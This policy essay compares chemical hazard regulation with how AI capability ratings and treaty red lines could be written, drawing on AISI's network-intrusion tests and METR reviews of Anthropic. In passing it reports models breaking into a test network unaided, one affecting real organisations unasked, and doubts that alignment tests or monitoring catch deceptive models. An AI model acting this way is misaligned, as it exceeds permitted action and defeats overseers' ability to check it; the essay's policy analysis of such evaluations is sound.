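California could work out a daily limit for glyphosate from a single mouse experiment. The assumptions were debatable, but each step had a number. No such calculation is possible from the 12 successes against Zero Energy. It would need something like this:

expected damage = attackers with access × attempts by each × chance of success × average damage

The test measures the third quantity for one network without defenders. It also shows that money would not limit the second much, since $10,000 would pay for about 60 attempts at the median cost. Nobody knows the first or the last. The quantities also depend on one another, because a few successful attacks would lead companies to improve their defences and encourage other attackers to try.

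AISI has one curve that looks like a dose-response curve. It plots the number of steps a model completes against the number of tokens it uses, so it shows how ability grows with effort rather than how harm grows with use. In EPA's four-step procedure, the curve would help with hazard identification and perhaps with potency, but exposure would still have to be estimated.

### Evidence that outsiders cannot check

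IARC uses only publicly available evidence, while EFSA also used confidential company reports. AI risk ratings are closer to EFSA's practice, though outside reviewers of those ratings have often had less evidence to examine than EFSA did.

For METR's October review, Jurkovic and colleagues read only the internal version of Anthropic's August report, which included material missing from the public one. They were therefore judging Anthropic's account of the evidence rather than the evidence itself, whereas EFSA had the full reports of the mouse and rat experiments. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or remove parts of it but did neither, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions in response to its comments.

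They nevertheless called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Some of the withheld examples led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. As with the company experiments on glyphosate, withheld evidence could support or weaken the company's case.

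METR had far more access for its November assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, but it could publish less of what it saw. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

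That reason also serves Anthropic's commercial interests, but it reflects a real difference from toxicology. Publishing how a company made its AI research faster might increase the hazard by helping others build more capable models sooner, whereas publishing the number of tumours in a group of mice does not make glyphosate more dangerous.

Even full disclosure might not have settled the matter. METR found that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations, and its researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to combine it. The agencies that disagreed about glyphosate had similar trouble with the mouse tumours, but they at least shared definitions of "limited" and "sufficient" evidence. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring the risk that people lose control of AI. Companies report how their models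 score on alignment tests, but she says it is hard to tell whether training has merely taught the models to do well on those tests.

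## Whether a treaty list of AI capabilities would be misread

No treaty lists AI capabilities as hazards, so any such list is still only a proposal. The closest thing to a draft is a statement that Chinese and Western scientists signed in Beijing in March 2024, at one of the International Dialogues on AI Safety. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker, cites it alongside other proposals that would make governments or companies act once AI reaches a set level of ability. The statement has five "red lines" for AI systems:

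| Red line | What no system should do | What it restricts |
|---|---|---|
| Replication or improvement | Be able to copy or improve itself without human approval and help | Ability |
| Power seeking | Act to increase its own power unduly | Conduct |
| Weapons | Substantially increase people's ability to design weapons of mass destruction | Effect on users |
| Cyberattacks | Be able to carry out attacks by itself that cause serious losses | Ability and outcome |
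| Deception | Be able to mislead its designers or regulators consistently about the other four | Ability |

The fourth line already mixes hazard with harm. GPT-6 Astra broke into AISI's simulated company network, Zero Energy, without human help and without causing any losses. The model has arguably crossed the line if the criterion is ability, but not if it is losses.

Other texts are less specific or use a different measure. The Global Call for AI Red Lines, launched at the United Nations in September 2025, asked governments to agree on red lines by the end of 2026 but did not draft them. That November, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published a draft agreement that caps the computing power used in training, a measure that is a rougher guide to what a model can do.

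### The case that a list would mislead

Narayanan and Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argued in *AI safety is not a model property* (2024) that nobody can tell whether a model is safe without knowing how people will use it. In their example, a user could request the same persuasive email to sell shoes or to steal passwords, and the model would lack the information to distinguish the two, because the harmful part may be a link that the user adds later. They conclude that most defences against misuse belong outside the model, for instance in the filters that scan incoming mail. On this view, a treaty that listed persuasive writing would cover every chatbot without giving governments any information about fraud.

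Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) proposed in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* that researchers should measure marginal risk instead, meaning the risk a model adds to what people can already do. Their procedure has six steps:

1. Identify the threat, including who would attack and how.
2. Estimate the risk that exists without the model.
3. Describe the existing defences.
4. Look for evidence that the model adds to the risk.
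5. Ask how easily defenders could deal with the addition.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body set up by AI companies, describes an experiment that fits the fourth step. Novices simulate the main stages of a biological attack, some with a model and some without, and researchers compare their success rates. If 10% succeed without the model and 12% with it, the model raises the success rate by two percentage points, even if its answers look expert.

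In the Zero Energy test, GPT-5.6 Sol never captured the network, so the newer models would help an attacker who previously had only that model. The test does not show how much they would help a team of skilled hackers, who might have broken in anyway.

Marginal risk depends heavily on the baseline. If each new model is allowed to raise attackers' success rate by up to 5% over the previous one, ten releases can raise the rate by 63% without any of them failing the test. A fixed baseline, such as what people could do in 2024, would avoid this.

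The email example also fits some capabilities better than others. A model that attacks a network by itself has far more information about the situation than one that writes a single message. In AISI's 2026 exercise, Claude Mythos 5 affected real organisations although no user had asked it to. Narayanan and Kapoor do consider capability tests useful as an early warning of what attackers will soon be able to do. Boobis and colleagues made a similar concession about hazard categories for chemicals.

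### The case for listing by capability

Supporters of a list can agree that harm depends on use and still think a treaty should not wait to see how a capability is used. Testers can measure a capability before a company releases a model, but exposure becomes visible only after release and can rise overnight, and permanently, once the weights are public.

The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a report by contributors largely from Chinese companies and institutions, applies this reasoning selectively. It recommends responding quickly to harms that are frequent and spread fast, and monitoring harms that build up slowly. It calls for capability thresholds set in advance only where the consequences could be widespread and hard to reverse. A treaty that followed this advice would have a short list, probably including help with biological weapons but not most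 kinds of fraud.

A list also makes agreement easier. Open Philanthropy points out that commitments that take effect only at a threshold are compatible with many beliefs about AI progress. A government that thinks dangerous models are decades away can sign, because it expects the duties to impose no burden until then.

How much we need to know about exposure depends on what a listing requires. Suppose a listing makes five companies spend $10 million each on tests and reports, and might help prevent a disaster costing $100 billion. The listing is worth the money if it lowers the probability of the disaster by at least 0.05 percentage points. A ban that cost the world $50 billion in lost benefits would have to lower it by at least 50 percentage points. These figures are invented, but they show why ignorance about exposure is a good reason to require tests and reports and a much weaker reason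 for a ban.

### Setting the acceptable risk first

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, start from the amount of risk society should accept. A risk threshold might limit how many percentage points a model may add to the probability that cybercriminals cause a given amount of damage. They consider such thresholds more principled than capability thresholds but harder to apply, because estimates of AI risk are unreliable. They therefore recommend that companies define risk thresholds, use them to help set capability thresholds, and rely mainly on the capability thresholds when making decisions. They think regulators should eventually define the acceptable risk.

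California used the same order of reasoning for glyphosate when it worked back from a tolerable cancer risk to a daily dose. The equivalent for hacking would start from a tolerable amount of damage and work back to a success rate. Suppose governments would tolerate $1 billion a year in added damage, each attacker tries ten companies a year, and a successful attack costs $2 million. The success rate that reaches the limit is:

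$1 billion ÷ (attackers × 10 × $2 million) = 50 ÷ attackers

| Attackers with access | Success rate that reaches the limit |
|---|---|
| 20 | None, since even certain success would cause only $400 million of damage |
| 200 | 25% |
| 2,000 | 2.5% |

If nobody knows whether there are 20 attackers or 2,000, the calculation gives no usable threshold. California had an easier task because it was setting a dose for one person and did not need to know how many people were exposed.

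Later researchers have tried to estimate the missing quantities. In 2025 SaferAI, a French non-profit, published nine models of AI-assisted hacking. Each divides an attack into steps and estimates how AI changes the number of attackers, how often they attack, their chance of success and the damage. Experts, and language models simulating experts, based these estimates on AI systems' scores on hacking tests. Making the assumptions visible is an improvement, but the estimates still rest mostly on judgement.

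Such judgements are uncertain. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 272 experts on 24 AI risks. On average, the experts gave "AI possessing dangerous capabilities" a 21.5% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if nobody took new precautions. A catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. They put the chance at 10% or more for 18 of the risks. If those 18 were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be at least 85%. They are not independent, and some overlap, so the implied chance is lower. Saeri and colleagues describe the figures as summaries of belief, not calibrated frequencies, and a treaty would need something firmer to justify a numerical limit.

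Even a rough risk threshold would make a list harder to misread, because the parties could state in each entry which harm they wanted to prevent and how much of it they would tolerate. This would be politically difficult, because governments would have to agree openly on how much harm to tolerate.

### A limit on how far AI exceeds people

On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed a limit on AI's overall ability, which would not need a list of separate capabilities. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* describes a limit on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Companies would agree on a series of thresholds and would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. The limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improve. According to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin,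 2026), the first threshold would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do, but the proposal gives no figure for it. The proposal also does not specify who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

The suggested measure is perplexity, which Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had proposed a week earlier. In pretraining, the first stage of its training, a language model learns to predict the next fragment of text. Its loss is the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the fragment that actually came next. Perplexity is *e* raised to the loss. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) gives OpenAI's loss on its own unpublished code as about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, and about 0.76 when its models began to solve open problems in mathematics. With natural logarithms,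 these are perplexities of about 2.7 and 2.1. A choice between two equally likely fragments would have a perplexity of 2.

Perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, is a better guide to ability than the amount of computing used in training, which the EU's AI Act uses. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a METR employee who thinks so because much recent progress seems to have come from using computing power more efficiently. But perplexity cannot show how far AI exceeds people. In 2022 Shlegeris and colleagues found that people are worse at predicting the next fragment of text than even fairly small language models, although those models were much less capable than people at nearly everything else.

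Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's own losses and welcomed the idea of shared measures, but argued that loss has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit:

- It leaves out what models learn after pretraining, especially through reinforcement learning, which rewards them for good results. GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, about 0.904, yet Anthropic's capability index gives them 127 and 142.5, as The Rupture Brief reports.
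- Companies could easily game it.
- A cap on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks may be more dangerous.

Each company also measures loss on its own code, so the figures are not comparable.

Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimates the size of the first problem from models with public weights. Among models with the same perplexity, scores on a capability index rose about 52% as fast as they did among the best public-weight models, with a 95% interval of 35% to 75%. At that rate, a year's progress would take about 23 months under a cap. Ivanov doubts that the result would carry over to the leading companies' models. Companies forbidden to improve pretraining would also presumably work harder on other ways of improving their models.

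Pachocki had suggested combining loss with other measurements, so these objections apply mainly to using perplexity alone. OpenAI also has a partial answer to the objection about reinforcement learning. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September, calls for structured safety documentation before a company continues any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a safety case, an evidence-based argument about risk like those used in aviation. A treaty that required a safety case would regulate risk as well as ability.

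### How the press and officials have read AI ratings

The clearest misreading so far concerns OpenAI's "High" level. In December 2025 the company announced that it was preparing as though each new model could reach a High level of cybersecurity capability. Reuters reported that the models could pose a "high" cybersecurity risk, which changed a statement about what models could do into one about how much danger they posed.

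OpenAI had encouraged this reading, much as IARC had with the old title of its Monographs. The first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, in 2023, rated models by level of "risk", and the company switched to levels of capability only in 2025. The mistake is also smaller than the one about glyphosate, where readers who took Group 2A as a high risk mistook the strength of the evidence for the size of the danger. Companies choose their thresholds because the capabilities would pose what the Frontier Model Forum calls "intolerable levels of risk" without sufficient safeguards, so a journalist who writes "high risk" has left out the safeguards.

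News reports on the "Critical" rating in 2026 were mostly accurate. In August, when OpenAI could not yet rule that level out, SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI reveals upcoming Astra model may possess 'critical’ hacking capabilities* (2026) applied the word to the model's capabilities. Asharq Al-Awsat's *OpenAI Flags Possible Critical Cybersecurity Risk in Upcoming Model, Tightens Controls* (2026) called it a risk in the headline but referred correctly to capabilities in the article. In September, Kovacs (2026), in *OpenAI’s Astra Crosses ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold After Finding Zero-Days*, explained what a model must be able to do to reach the level. Fried (2026), in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber capabilities*, went further and covered exposure, reporting that only a limited group of testers would have the model's full power.

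The headline of Fadilpašić (2026) may reflect a different error. *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity* goes on to say that the company "releases it anyway", which implies that the rating was a reason not to release the model. Under OpenAI's policy, the rating is a reason to add safeguards, so the headline presents a finding as advice, as some people did with IARC's label for processed meat. The wording could also be a deliberate criticism of the policy. Five articles are too few to show how often journalists get this wrong, but one of the five put "risk" in its headline, and readers often see only the headline.

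Officials have not all used "hazard" and "risk" in the same way. AISI treated Critical as a claim about ability and tested it. *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (Khoo, Foo and Lee, 2025), a framework from Singapore's government technology agency and a university, instead describes systems with more capabilities as "inherently riskier". It uses this to decide which systems need closer scrutiny. That is sensible as a first sorting, but a system with many capabilities may be quite safe if it has no access to anything important. The framework also uses "hazard" for the harm that results from a failure, such as a data breach. A treaty that called a capability a hazard would need to define the word, since some officials would otherwise expect a list of harms.

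Nobody seems to have published an experiment on how people read AI capability ratings. A useful one would show some participants the words "High capability" and others "High risk", tell half of each group who can use the model, and ask everyone how likely harm is and what the company should do. The experiments on phones suggest that changing the word might correct people's beliefs about what the testers did without making them less worried.

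### Taking an unlisted capability to be safe

A list can also mislead people about what it leaves out. In 2023 Altman, Brockman and their colleague Ilya Sutskever argued that companies should be free to develop models below a significant capability threshold without the kind of regulation they proposed for superintelligence. They warned that regulators should "be careful not to water down the focus" on the most powerful systems, according to the news site The Decoder. That is a reasonable way to set priorities, but people could easily take "below the threshold" to mean "harmless".

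Matteucci and colleagues took more care, leaving systems with little of "Property X" out of their analysis but noting that such systems could still be hazardous in a dangerous setting. A capability list would miss most of the structural harms they described, such as unemployment, which can occur when a system works as intended and nobody means harm.

A capability may be missing from a list for at least four reasons:

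- Testers looked for it properly and did not find it.
- Testers looked, but their tests were too weak.
- Nobody has looked.
- Governments blocked the listing.

Only the first reason is reassuring. Chrysotile has stayed off the Rotterdam Convention's list for the fourth reason. For AI, the second and third may be more common. Open Philanthropy warned that capability tests were not on track to play the role governments and companies expect of them.

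Wrongly assuming that a model is safe could be worse than exaggerating the danger of a listed capability, because nobody may notice the mistake until the model causes harm. Exaggeration leads to unnecessary precautions, and someone affected by them will usually complain. A treaty could reduce the problem by publishing a second list of capabilities that testers have looked for and not found, with the date and the tests. It would then be clear that anything on neither list had not been examined.

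### A sample entry

Suppose the drafters of a treaty wanted to list the ability that Zero Energy tested. A bad entry might read:

> Item 4. High-risk cyber AI: models that pose a critical risk to computer networks.

This entry invites every mistake made with glyphosate. It asserts a risk that nobody has estimated, and it gives no test, so two governments could examine the same model and disagree about whether it is covered. Since it mentions no duty, readers may assume that the treaty bans such models. A better entry would be longer:

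| Part | Item 4. Unaided network intrusion (capability only, risk not assessed) |
|---|---|
| Capability | Taking control of a well-protected company network without human help, starting from inside it |
| Test conditions | Twelve runs on a network new to the model, with its safeguards off, automated defences on, no security staff and no internet access. One success is enough. |
| Strength of evidence | Strong for this network: one model succeeded in 12 of 12 runs and another in all 11 that it completed. One institute ran the tests. |
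| Not assessed | Breaking in from outside, the effect of security staff, ways around the safeguards, who would have access, and likely damage |
| Duty | The developer must report the result within 30 days, and submit a risk assessment before it releases the model or publishes its weights. Listing does not ban the model. |

One success is enough for listing because the entry concerns only the hazard, and attackers can try repeatedly. If the treaty instead required ten successes in 12 runs, a model that succeeded 70% of the time would go unlisted about three times in four. Under the one-success rule, even a model that succeeds only 20% of the time has a 93% chance of being listed. The developer would report the success rate separately, much as Doe and colleagues wanted potency reported for carcinogens.

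The better entry would help officials and lawyers most, because they have to read all of it. Most other people would see at most its title, so the title includes a note that nobody has assessed the risk. Insurers or corporate buyers might still refuse to deal with listed models, as some certification schemes refuse listed pesticides. No wording can prevent this, but the row on what was not assessed would show them what else they needed to find out.

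### Screening and risk profiles

The Stockholm Convention, which restricts chemicals that persist in the environment, keeps hazard and risk apart by dealing with them at different stages:

1. A government proposes a chemical, and a committee of experts screens it. The committee checks whether the chemical persists, builds up in living things, travels long distances and can cause harm. Persistence can mean, for example, that half of it remains in water after two months.
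2. If the chemical passes, the committee prepares a risk profile. This asks whether the chemical's long-range spread is likely to cause harm serious enough to justify global action. Lack of full scientific certainty does not stop the process.
3. The committee then examines possible controls, including their costs and the available alternatives.
4. The treaty's parties decide whether to list the chemical for elimination or restriction.

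A chemical is therefore not banned just because it passes the screening. The risk profile also does not require a precise probability, so an AI treaty could use the same kind of assessment even though the number of attackers is unknown.

Besides the ability to cause harm, the screening criteria cover how long a chemical persists and how far it travels. A chemical that persists and travels far will probably reach many people, so these properties help to predict exposure before anyone has measured it. An AI treaty could screen for similar properties, such as how much a model costs to run, whether anyone can download it, and how soon competitors are likely to match it. This would answer part of Narayanan and Kapoor's objection at the first stage.

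The main drawback is slowness. The EU proposed chlorpyrifos in 2021, four years before the parties agreed to eliminate it. In AI, a model's partial success on AISI's easier network came only about eight months before the complete success on Zero Energy. An AI treaty would probably have to attach a light duty to the screening stage, as the sample entry does, and reserve stricter limits for capabilities that have a risk profile.

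A listing under the Stockholm Convention is also harder for one government to block. If the parties cannot reach consensus, they can list a chemical by a three-quarters majority, as they did in 2015 with the wood preservative pentachlorophenol despite India's objection.

Many governments could not write an AI risk profile by themselves. The World Internet Conference assessed 24 countries and found most of them weaker in technical evaluation and verification than in setting up institutions. Fewer than 30% had fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. Such reports are among the few sources of evidence about how AI capabilities cause harm in practice. A shared committee like the Stockholm Convention's would have to do much of the work on risk profiles for these governments.
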